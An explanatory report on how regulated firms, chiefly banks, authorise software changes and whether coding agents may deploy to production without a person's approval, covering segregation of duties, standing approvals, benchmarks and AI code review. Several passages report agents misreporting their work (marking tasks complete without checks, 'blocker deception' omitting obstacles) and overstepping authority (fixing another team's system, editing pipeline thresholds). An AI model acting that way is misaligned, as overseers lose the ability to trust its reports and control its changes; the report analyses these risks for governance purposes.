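# Authorising autonomous AI changes to production software in regulated firms

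## How a code change reaches production in a regulated firm

Banks, payment firms, medical manufacturers and electricity companies constantly change the software they depend on. A change may correct one line on a payments screen or replace the system that holds every account. Either can stop a service that customers need, so regulated firms use a procedure called change management, in which staff request, test, approve, deploy and record each change. Much of this work can now be done by coding agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out multi-step software tasks without a person directing each step. A firm that adopts them must decide whether an agent may put a change into production (the live systems that customers and the business depend on) without a person reading it first.

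*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers more than a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 per firm. Only 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, but that came to more than 13,700 incidents, 14% of which customers could notice. Changes were the root cause of 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

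### One change at a bank

Monzo, a British bank whose software consists of several thousand small programs called services, has described its procedure in enough detail for an outsider to follow a change through it. Suppose a product manager notices that the app shows some pending card payments twice and asks for a fix. The request normally becomes a ticket, which is a written proposal to alter a system and the first entry in the record of the change.

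An engineer then writes the correction or chooses one generated by AI. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Suhail Patel, who leads Monzo's platform group, described engineers using AI tools to generate 10 or 20 candidate versions within hours and choosing the best, where writing and refining code once took days. The system that stores the code logs who changed which lines and when. The engineer submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that must pass checks and approval before anyone merges it into the main copy of the code, from which the bank deploys.

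Automated tests run on the pull request and mark it as passed or failed. At Monzo, they run in a temporary environment that contains only the services the engineer changed and uses a shared test system for everything else. The bank's automated checks are compulsory. InfoQ reports that an engineer who wants to bypass one must escalate to several people and justify the exception through a formal process.

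A person then reviews the change. In 2022 Monzo required one review by an engineer on the team that owns the service, after which the author could merge and deploy. Monzo's *How we deploy to production over 100 times a day* (2022) calls this surprisingly light for a bank and stresses that it is a minimum. This step combines review and approval. Review means examining a change for faults, and it produces evidence. Approval means permitting the deployment, which requires authority from the firm, however carefully the reviewer has read the code. The two are easy to confuse because the development platform keeps the reviewer's name, comments and decision in one place.

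The engineer deploys with a typed command. Monzo's pipeline, the chain of software that carries code to production, rejects any version that has not already gone to staging, a test copy of the live system. The pipeline also logs what happened and when. A firm can instead release a new version in stages. The FCA explains that in a canary deployment, the new version might take 10% of the traffic while the old one handles 90%, and the firm increases the new version's share as it becomes more confident in it. In late 2022, Monzo used a cruder method, quickly replacing every running copy and then checking the measurements.

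If the measurements are bad, software performs a rollback without waiting for a human decision, returning the system to its state before the change. The engineer learns the outcome from a chat message, which serves as another record. Monzo's *Argo Rollouts at scale* (2022) lists some of the triggers: more than 20% of calls between services failing, any crash, or a large spike in database errors. These triggers are better at catching software that fails than software that runs normally but does the wrong thing. A correction that ran quickly and without errors but hid genuine card payments from customers would set off none of the three.

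Monzo's route is short compared with the one at Morgan Stanley, the American investment bank. An engineer there listed everything needed to get one line of code into production and counted 81 steps for the paperwork and its approval, with up to seven or eight approvers, as Paul recounted in *Automated Change Management* (2022). Finished changes waited an average of three and a half days for approval, then half a day for deployment.

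### Why the maker may not be the only approver

Both banks required a second person to be involved in a change, although their paperwork differed. Under this principle, called segregation of duties, whoever makes a change may not be the only person to approve and deploy it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, says the purpose is to ensure that no individual controls a process from end to end.

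The most ordinary reason to require a second person is error. Authors tend to read what they meant to write, so a colleague is more likely to notice a mistake. Fraud is the older worry in banking. A programmer who could deploy alone could divert small sums and then alter the report that would have revealed it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, warns in its guidelines *Operational risk* (2026) that conflicting duties without a second party may lead to "concealment of losses, errors or other inappropriate actions". It describes dual control, the safeguard against this, as two or more separate entities acting together, and notes that these are "usually persons". Auditors, who arrive months later, also need evidence that someone entitled to permit the change did so, and the author's own word is poor evidence.

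The case for having a second person approve a change is much stronger than the case for adding more approvers. Paul, of Morgan Stanley, took the view that "separation of duties only has to be one person". Many firms nevertheless send their riskier changes to a change advisory board, a committee that assesses, authorises and schedules them. In the FCA's sample, these boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they examined, and some rejected none in 2019. The boards may add little, or teams may drop weak proposals before the meeting. The FCA suspected that many boards mainly decide when changes go live. DORA found no evidence that more formal, external approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

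### Three kinds of change

Firms use different procedures for different kinds of change. Most sort changes into three categories from ITIL, a widely adopted body of guidance on running IT services.

A standard change is routine and pre-approved, so nobody approves each instance. The FCA's glossary describes it as low risk, relatively common and following a specified procedure. Atlassian, which sells software for managing such work, gives the examples of adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical one. In ServiceNow, a widely used change-record system, standard changes skip both peer approval and the advisory board, according to its manual, *Change types* (2026). A procedure must have a record of success before it qualifies. At Stanford University IT, for example, a change must first go through the normal process at least three to five times without a problem.

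A normal change follows the complete process. Firms give extra scrutiny to major changes, which are normal changes with high risk or high impact. In the FCA's data, 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, more than twice the overall rate. Firms single out these changes because they are dangerous, so the higher rate does not show that the scrutiny failed.

An emergency change cannot wait, typically because a service is down or a security hole is open. Staff make the change first and complete part of the process later. Stanford University IT, for example, reviews and approves such changes afterwards. The firms in the FCA review made over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, between 3% and 5% of all changes, although a few firms classed almost 20% of theirs as emergencies. About 1.5% of emergency changes led to a new incident, slightly below the average. The FCA cautions that an incident was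 often already open, so a failed fix may not have been counted as a new one.

Code changes do not fit the standard category well. One router replacement is much like the last, but every code change is different, even when it goes through the same pipeline. A firm cannot describe the content of future code changes in advance, so to pre-approve them it has to set conditions, such as which systems they affect, which tests they pass and how large they are. A standing approval is given once and covers every future change that meets the stated conditions.

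### Deployment without an individual approver, before coding agents

Morgan Stanley built something close to this before coding agents were in use. In its old risk assessment, the person making a change answered eight questions, and people made so many changes that they gave the same answers each time. The bank replaced the questions with a calculated score. According to Paul, the inputs included the size of the change, how long it took to carry out, whether the deployment was automated, the system's history of incidents and failed deployments, and how much harm a failure of that system would do. The team tested its scoring rules against records of past changes and gave more weight to the factors that tracked incidents most closely. A change that scored under the threshold went to production without a human approver. Paul told his audience that the bank had automated approval, not abolished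 it.

In a six-month pilot in 2021, the bank put 1,500 changes to 58 systems through the new route, and none caused an incident. At the bank's usual incident rate of about 1.5%, about 22 would have. The comparison overstates the method's benefit because the pilot admitted only changes that already looked safe. It does support the narrower claim that a firm can identify a large group of changes for which the human approver was preventing very little. By the time of Paul's talk in 2022, about 10% of the bank's software changes took this route.

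Other financial firms had also removed people from parts of the route. Plaid, which connects financial apps to bank accounts, was releasing hundreds of times a day with automatic monitoring and rollback (Robinson, *How to let hundreds of deployments every day work without tears*, 2023). The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had better success rates, though they also tended to have less old technology, which makes changes easier.

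So some deployments already went ahead without individual approval, but at Monzo and Morgan Stanley a person still read the code. Morgan Stanley kept code review by a colleague to preserve the separation of duties, and automated only the steps that came after it.

### The three lines of defence

The team behind the Morgan Stanley score needed a risk exception from the firm before it could depart from the change procedure, even for a pilot. Banks organise this kind of internal permission and challenge through the "three lines of defence", which the Basel Committee expects them to apply to operational risk, including technology risk.

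The first line is the business unit that owns the risk. For the duplicated card payments, this is the payments team and its managers, who assess what could go wrong and put controls in place. The second line is an independent risk function. It makes its own assessment of the risk, challenges the first line's assessment and monitors whether the controls are in place. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

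The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, reissued the Three Lines Model in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* keep internal audit as the independent third line. Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that auditors give assurance and advice without taking on management responsibility or decision-making authority. An auditor who approved deployments would later have to audit their own decisions.

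In change management, the Basel Committee expects the first line to assess new products, processes and systems, and the second line to challenge those assessments. These are much larger than a pull request, so a risk function can challenge the assessments well without reading any code. The only people who usually read an individual change are therefore engineers in the first line.

### Four degrees of agent involvement

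Coding agents remove people from this procedure one step at a time. An article on the trade site Platform Engineering distinguishes four levels. The article also promotes one vendor's products, but its scheme is useful, and the table adapts it to the steps above.

| Degree | What the agent does | What people stop doing | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests code | Proposes code while an engineer works | Composing some of the code | Accept each suggestion; review, approve, merge and deploy |
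| 2. Submits pull requests | Plans, writes and tests a change, then submits it | Writing the change | Review, approve and merge each change |
| 3. Deploys low-risk changes | Takes changes that meet set conditions all the way to production | Reading and approving each low-risk change | Set the conditions; review and approve riskier changes |
| 4. Deploys any change | Initiates changes of every kind and deploys them | Reading and approving any change, and often requesting it | Set overall limits and respond to failures |

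The second degree already puts some strain on segregation of duties, because an engineer who instructs an agent and then approves its pull request is arguably both maker and approver, even though the record shows two names. The third degree breaks with it further by removing the human reader whom Morgan Stanley kept.

On public evidence, most systems are at the second degree. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, examined research prototypes and commercial platforms and found that people still controlled merging. None of the systems let an agent alter the approval steps, deployment policy or rollback thresholds without human approval. They relied partly on vendors' published documentation, so a bank's private arrangements could go further. They also see a risk that a firm will extend an agent's authority gradually, first letting it write patches and later letting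 it edit the pipeline's settings, with each step seeming reasonable at the time. An agent that could raise Monzo's 20% error threshold would have much more power than one that fixes a payments screen, because it would affect every later deployment.

At the third degree, an agent writes the same payments fix, the tests pass, a calculated score is low, and the pipeline deploys it. The ticket, test results and deployment log are all in order, but the space for a reviewer's name is empty. Because no person has read the change, it is unclear who permitted it.

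## Why good code is not the same as permission to deploy it

Permission to deploy a change is a decision the bank makes, separate from whether the code works. A bank would confuse the two if it argued that nobody needed to permit the change because the payments screen now works and a person's approval would have added nothing.

A change is good if it does what the firm wanted, breaks nothing else, opens no security hole and leaves the code easy to maintain. An agent is good if nearly all of its changes are good. Engineers can measure the quality of both. They may measure it badly, but the quality itself does not depend on their measurement or on anyone's position in the firm.

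Authority to deploy is a right that exists only if someone entitled to accept the risk has granted it. It covers particular systems and comes with conditions. A bank can withdraw it from an engineer whose code is as good as ever, and an excellent engineer at another bank never had it. Testing either engineer's code more thoroughly would not give them that authority.

Managers should look at the quality of an AI's changes before they authorise it to deploy them, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept. For example, a bank may know that one change in 200 will fail, but it still has to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable for payments.

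### Good changes without permission, and bad changes with it

Suppose the manager of the payments team has given standing approval for small fixes to the screen that shows pending card payments. An agent correctly removes duplicated payments from the screen and stays within the approval. The change is good and authorised, and anyone who asks later can find out that it worked and why the bank allowed it.

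Now suppose the agent notices the same fault in the program that produces monthly statements, which belongs to another team, and fixes it there too. The code is correct, but the approval covered only the payments screen. The statements team may have stopped all changes until the year-end statements go out. If its system fails that night, its engineers will look for the cause without knowing that the agent changed the program an hour earlier. Even though the fix works, deploying it exposed the bank to a risk that nobody with the authority to accept it had considered.

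Better agents may produce more cases like this. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests AI-written changes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) and gives marks for thoroughness. If the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. That is good engineering within one open-source project, but in a bank the neighbouring part may belong to people who have not authorised any change. An agent can therefore score higher on this test while exceeding its authority.

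Developers train some restraint into their models. OpenAI says that when a user does not reply, its model GPT-6 Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions. This is useful, but it leaves the agent to judge which decisions are consequential, and the agent cannot know about the statements team's freeze unless someone tells it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of how to run such systems, describes a case that involves no humans. A system assigns a job to one worker program and later reassigns it to another without notifying the first. The first worker continues, making no mistake that it could detect, and tries to save its result. Only a check on which worker currently owns the job stops it. Owning the job entitles the replacement to have its result checked, but does not make that result correct.

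A change can be fully authorised and still be bad, because approval does not improve the code. Suppose the agent's fix hides some genuine payments but meets every condition of the standing approval and goes live. Customers suffer and the bank has to repair the damage, but nobody has broken a rule. The manager who gave the approval accepted that some changes would fail, and the bank can now ask that manager whether the conditions were too loose.

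If the faulty fix had also gone beyond the approval, a rollback would remove the fault but not the weakness that let an unapproved change through. Engineers might well add a test for hidden payments. The test would catch that fault next time, but the pipeline would still accept other changes that nobody had approved.

When an AI agent deploys a good change without permission, the breach is easy to ignore because no incident follows. A firm that judges changes only by their results will count the change as a success, and will have no reason to find out how the agent got past its limits until an agent does the same thing with a bad change.

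### What current measurements of quality cover

The FrontierCode tests come close to a human reviewer's judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models can already write correct code, and that the harder question is whether a maintainer, the person who looks after an open-source project and decides what goes into it, would merge that code. In the method described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on one problem in a copy of a real project. Its solution is then checked against tests the agent has not seen and a marking scheme written by a maintainer, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions.

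More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for version 2.0 from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours on every task. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. The instructions leave some requirements unstated, as a colleague's request would. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 49.1%, according to the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version scored 32.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

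The 49.1% figure is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Each solution earns a weighted total of marks, and one that fails an essential requirement earns zero. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, at least 49.1% of the solutions must have met all the essential requirements. The exact share cannot be worked out from the score alone, but if those solutions averaged 80% of the available marks, about 61% of all solutions met the essential requirements.

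It also does not show that agents write worse changes than people do. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition reports that its checks often found subtle edge cases in the original changes. The agents are therefore held to a higher standard than the projects applied to their own code.

A bank should worry more that the marks do not depend on how many customers use a system, what its failure would cost or whether anyone could reverse the damage. The maintainers who wrote the marking schemes did not have to run the resulting code and deal with the consequences. A change to payments and a change to an internal report would get the same marks if the code were equally good.

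An average can also hide unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

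Small differences between models grow when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind under this stricter test.

It also matters whether a model fails at random or always on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers to a question right about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because it failed a few questions nearly every time and got the rest right. A firm can find such a weakness by testing in advance, although retrying will not fix it. Across all 18 models, consistent failures explained only about half of the shortfall. The other half came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, which a firm could easily miss in a short trial.

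These were single questions with no coding involved, and the researchers chose ones that some model had already failed. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. A bank cannot use 85.8% to forecast how its coding agent will perform, but it does have a reason to run the same task several times, with small variations, before trusting the agent with that kind of work.

In *Soei*, Intel researchers Khan and Kumar K S (2026) analysed 45 sessions of real work in which one of them had used a coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human instruction to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. They estimate that 23.4% of these (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without any independent check after the last edit. The agent also marked 322 items on its to-do list complete after editing files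 for them, and in 57.8% of those cases the edits had not yet been checked.

When the agent did check its work, it mostly ran the changed program or looked at the result in a browser. Formal tests made up 4.5% of its checks. The study counted failed checks too, so the 76.6% of episodes that included a check did not all end with working code. It also did not capture any testing the developer did by hand. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a check. The study's first classifier put the unchecked share at 42.1% because it overlooked many informal checks. The study covered only one developer and one product, so it does not show how common the problem is elsewhere. It is still good evidence that an agent may report a task as "complete" when it has only stopped working on it.

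Jarmak gives a starker example from 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in all of its trials, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

An agent may also leave out the fact a reviewer most needs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". If the agent working on card payments could not open the file of sample transactions, skipped that check and reported that the job was done, the reviewer would see nothing wrong. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so a new version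 can behave better in general while reporting its problems less reliably.

In a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models. This comparison helps a firm choose between the two, but the firm can't use it to estimate how many flags to expect in a thousand changes.

None of this research followed agents' changes into live systems, where a regulated firm's losses occur. A firm needs its own records to learn how changes perform there, kept separately for each agent and type of system. Those records will also have gaps. A rate of failed changes leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, and it counts a misspelt label the same as a lost payment. The number of recorded defects depends on how hard people look for them. Security scans are better at finding familiar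 kinds of flaw than new ones, and a serious flaw can go unnoticed for years. Some risks never appear in the code. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in the logs of 16 of their 45 sessions.

Ruling out rare failures also takes many observations. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials with no failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For Morgan Stanley's pilot, which had a clean record over 1,500 changes, that is one in 500. To show that some kind of disaster happens less than once in 100,000 changes, a firm would need about 300,000 changes without one. At 35,000 changes a year, the 2019 average for the firms in the FCA's review, that would take more than eight years.

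### When review pays for itself

A firm that has a rough idea of how often an agent's changes fail can work out when to pay a person to look for faults. Let p be the probability that a change still contains a harmful defect after the automated tests, and d the share of those defects that review would catch. Let c be the average cost of a defect that reaches production, and r the cost of one review. Review prevents an expected loss of p × d × c, so it pays when:

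p × d × c > r

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of changes contain a defect (p), reviewers catch 60% of those defects (d) and each review costs £100 (r). Reviewers would then catch a defect in 0.3% of changes, or about one in 333, so each defect caught would cost the bank about £33,000. Review saves money if a defect in production would cost more than that.

Suppose a bank uses one agent on two systems and it is equally good at both. A defect in an internal log, which engineers consult when something breaks, might cost £2,000 in staff time. Reviewing a change to the log would cost £100 and save £6 on average, so the bank should let the agent skip review there. A defect in payments might cost £500,000, so the same review would save £1,500 on average and the bank should require it. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, and argues that evidence from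 one class does not carry over to another.

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Illustrative assumption | p | d | r | Review pays if a defect costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5% | 60% | £100 | £33,000 |
| The agent makes a tenth as many defects | 0.05% | 60% | £100 | £333,000 |
| Reviewers catch a third as many | 0.5% | 20% | £100 | £100,000 |
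| Review costs a fifth as much | 0.5% | 60% | £20 | £6,700 |

A firm has to estimate p from its own history, because no sound method converts a benchmark score into p. The best agent on FrontierCode 2.0 scores 49.1%, but the benchmark's tasks are hard, and it marks design and style as well as faults. A value of 0.5% for p is compatible with that score because p covers only the harmful defects that remain in a firm's ordinary changes after its own tests. The FCA's finding that 1.6% of changes caused an incident is more comparable to p, but those changes date from 2019.

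The catch rate, d, is even harder to estimate. In a worked example about checking automated graders, Jarmak supposes that 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would then contain two defects, and missing one of them would change the estimated catch rate by 50 percentage points. To get a usable estimate, a firm has to test its reviewers on a set with many more known defects than they would normally see.

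Reviewers may also catch mostly defects that cost little. If they often spot untidy code but rarely notice missing payments, the calculation will overstate how much money they save, because it multiplies the number of defects they catch by the average cost of all defects.

### Choosing the acceptable loss

Even with perfect figures, the calculation would leave out how large the worst losses could be, which matters to a bank. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bank makes 100,000 changes a year to each of two systems, and that 0.5% of the changes, or 500, contain a defect. In one system, every defect costs £20,000. In the other, nearly all defects cost nothing, but one in 10,000 costs £200 million. The average cost of a defect is £20,000 in both, which is below the break-even point, so the formula favours skipping review in both.

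One system would lose a bank £10 million every year, which the bank could budget for. Another would lose nothing in most years but have about a 5% chance each year of losing £200 million. A large bank might accept that risk, while a small one might not survive the loss. Measuring the code better would not settle whether a bank should accept it. That depends on how much risk the bank is willing to take, which should be decided by someone with the authority to take it.

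Someone also has to decide whose losses go into c, and the bank's customers would probably choose differently from the manager of a busy software team. Suppose a payments fault costs the bank £10,000 in repairs and complaints, and costs each of 5,000 customers £20 in fees and wasted time. If the bank counts only its own losses, the fault falls below the £33,000 threshold and review isn't worth its cost. If it also counts its customers' £100,000, the total is £110,000 and review is easily worth its cost.

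A firm can turn choices like these into thresholds that software enforces. Khan and Kumar K S propose five levels of autonomy. At the highest, an agent merges and deploys code within a policy that people set. An agent would lose its level automatically if its results got worse. Before an agent could run groups of other agents on connected work, they would require independent evidence for at least 95% of the tasks it marks complete; in their own data, the figure was 42.2%. A person with the authority to do so still has to choose 95% over 90% or 99%, even if software then checks whether an agent has reached it. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects organisations to do more of this work as AI takes over writing software, with defining goals and acceptable trade-offs becoming a central task.

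### If agents make fewer mistakes than people

Agents are improving quickly, and a sceptic can argue that human permission will soon add only delay. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineers who approve its work, their approval delays the change without making it safer. A wait of several days, as at Morgan Stanley, is also risky if the change closes a security hole.

On some tasks, agents already make fewer mistakes than people. Kelly and colleagues gave people the original question from each family, and they answered 90.8% correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the full set correctly. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and chose ones that earlier models had failed. The questions were also not about code. Still, a firm would be unwise to justify human approval on the grounds that people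 are more accurate.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent can still be useful by noticing faults that the agent misses. The break-even calculation depends on the share of the agent's defects that the reviewer catches, not on how many defects the reviewer would have made. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggle with different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and the models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. If faults in code follow a similar pattern, which would need testing, a person could improve the work of an agent that is better overall.

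However, the case for having a person read each change weakens as agents make fewer defects. In the illustrative table, reviewing the changes of an agent with a tenth as many defects is justified only where a defect would cost more than £333,000. Many systems would fall below that threshold, and for them the sceptic is right that individual review is not justified.

Even an agent that never made a coding mistake would need permission to deploy its changes, because flawless code can do something a bank does not want. For example, it could raise a fee before the bank has given customers notice. One standing approval can cover thousands of changes, so permission does not have to mean reviewing each one.

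Legal rules are another reason to require human permission. If a rule requires a person to approve a change, a firm subject to that rule cannot waive it, however low the AI's error rate. The payment card industry's standards body, for instance, has stated that AI cannot accept responsibility. The legal obligation does not show that the rule is a good one. Firms also have considerable freedom in how they arrange approval when a rule requires it but does not say that a person must approve every change separately.

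Correlated errors are a more lasting concern. Engineers on different teams tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas one agent can repeat a mistake in hundreds of services in an afternoon. Adding a second company's model may not help much. In one family of questions that Kelly and colleagues used, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three variants. The researchers had picked questions that tend to defeat models, which makes such overlap more likely than in ordinary work.

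An average error rate doesn't distinguish 300 separate faults over a year from the same fault in 300 services on one day, though only the second would be likely to stop a bank. The average is also weak evidence about rare disasters, since a firm might need hundreds of thousands of changes to learn how often they happen. An agent could therefore have a better record than people on everyday faults without anyone knowing how it compares on the worst ones.

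This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of how much an agent can do at once, but a poor one for making them read every change, because someone who reads 300 similar changes one at a time could easily approve them all. Limiting the number of services an agent may change in a day would be more effective. A person with authority has to set those limits, even if the agent writes better code than anyone in the firm.

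The bank's owners gain from faster releases and can choose to take the risk, but a customer whose rent payment fails has not consented to it. That is a reason to include customers' losses in the calculation, to compensate those who are harmed, and not to leave the decision to a team whose main concern is its release schedule. It is not always a reason for more human checking, because customers also suffer while a known fault waits for approval. If a £100 review saves less than £100 even when customers' losses are fully counted, customers would be better off if the bank spent the reviewer's time on a riskier change.

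## What review by people and by other AI systems adds

Whether reviewers catch a fault depends first on whether it is visible in the code. Suppose the agent fixes the duplicated card payments by hiding any pending payment that has the same shop and amount as another. A reviewer who knows that people sometimes buy two coffees from the same café in one morning will realise that this also hides genuine payments. The tests may have passed because nobody thought of that case.

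Other faults are not visible in the changed lines alone. A change to a list of payments may break another program that uses it, or new code may be fast on test data but slow on ten million accounts. A reviewer has to know the surrounding systems or run the change to catch these faults. The software developer Willison (2026) argues that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change".

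Reviewers also have less time for each line when a change is large. In 15 minutes, a reviewer can spend 18 seconds on each line of a 50-line change, but less than one second on each line of a 1,000-line change. AI reviewers don't tire as people do, but they also report fewer problems per line in large changes. In April 2026 InfoQ published Anthropic's figures for Code Review, a tool that sends several AI agents over each pull request. The tool reported an average of 7.5 issues on the company's pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than ten per thousand in the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the tool may miss more in them.

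Reviewers also behave differently as they see more pull requests written by AI. In a 2026 study cited in *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026), their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines, and pull requests waited more than three times as long. The longer wait suggests that reviewers were short of time and would have commented less whether or not the code was good, so the drop in comments may not mean that the code had improved.

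Trust in the author affects how closely a reviewer reads. Engineers learn which colleagues forget awkward cases, and they treat badly written code as a warning. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) points out that AI-written code gives less warning, because its bugs are harder to spot when the code around them looks polished. Developers who distrust code do not always check it. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it.

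### More changes than people can read

Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it.

The payments company Stripe has kept human review while its agents produce changes in large numbers. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents that work unsupervised on isolated machines, with no access to customer data or live systems. Software checks the style of each change and runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If a test fails and the software has no automatic fix, the agent gets one more attempt before the work goes back to the person responsible for it. In March 2026 InfoQ reported that these agents were producing over 1,300 pull requests a week, up from 1,000, and that people reviewed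 all of them. The code they work on supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year.

If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes 325 hours a week, or about eight people working full-time. A large payments company can spare that much staff time. Shared among 1,000 engineers, the work would take each of them less than 20 minutes a week.

Human review becomes harder to sustain as the number of changes grows. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, a full working day for more than 900 people. Even at two minutes each, which is too short to understand most changes, it would take 125 people a full day.

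In a survey published in November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if human review looks overwhelmed. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their organisations have coding agents check their own work, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since AI tools arrived, review had become slower for 38% of respondents and faster for 25%.

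In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers at their firms still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as code written by people. In answer to another question, 58% said they understood the intent of the changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests, which the pipeline already checks.

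Reviewers also lack guidance on where to look. Only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system, and 68% said they do not consistently know which changes need more scrutiny. Just 14% said their organisation consistently applied clear standards to AI-written code. These figures are based on respondents' opinions. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so most organisations have little evidence about how well their reviews work.

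### How Anthropic and OpenAI review code with AI

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses machines for most of its code review. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. By July, an agent that takes requests through Slack was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026).

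Review starts before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and checks it for simple errors. A second agent then reviews the change without access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. This should make the second agent less likely to accept the first one's reasoning, although both are Claude.

Once the pull request is open, the required automated tests run, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents search the change for bugs, other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the system posts those that survive the vote in order of severity. Another set of checks looks for security holes. Any unresolved bug or security finding also blocks the merge.

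A program called a classifier sorts changes by risk and determines whether each one needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the product always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automated tests.

Approved changes join a queue, where the tests run again on the newest version of the code. This catches changes that work separately but break each other. Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does, and the company releases it gradually while the author and an engineer on call watch for problems.

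Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. So the team greatly increased its output without a larger share of its changes failing in an obvious way. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been a fifth more reverts. The models, tests and kinds of work may also have changed over those months, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the process.

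The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. A bank could not adopt that target unchanged, because segregation of duties means the author cannot be the only approver.

One pull request in this process went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. The team also turns each past incident into a test of the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the reviewer scores better on these tests. A bank could do the same with its own incidents, and would learn more about its reviewer than it would from a public benchmark.

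Anthropic's figures suggest that its human reviewers had been missing a lot. Before the company adopted Code Review, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, but that probably understates how many were unhelpful, since an engineer can ignore a trivial comment without marking it. *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), from Kodus, which sells a similar tool, found that developers implemented only 33% of 180,739 AI suggestions, though the monthly rate rose from 25% to 48% over eight months.

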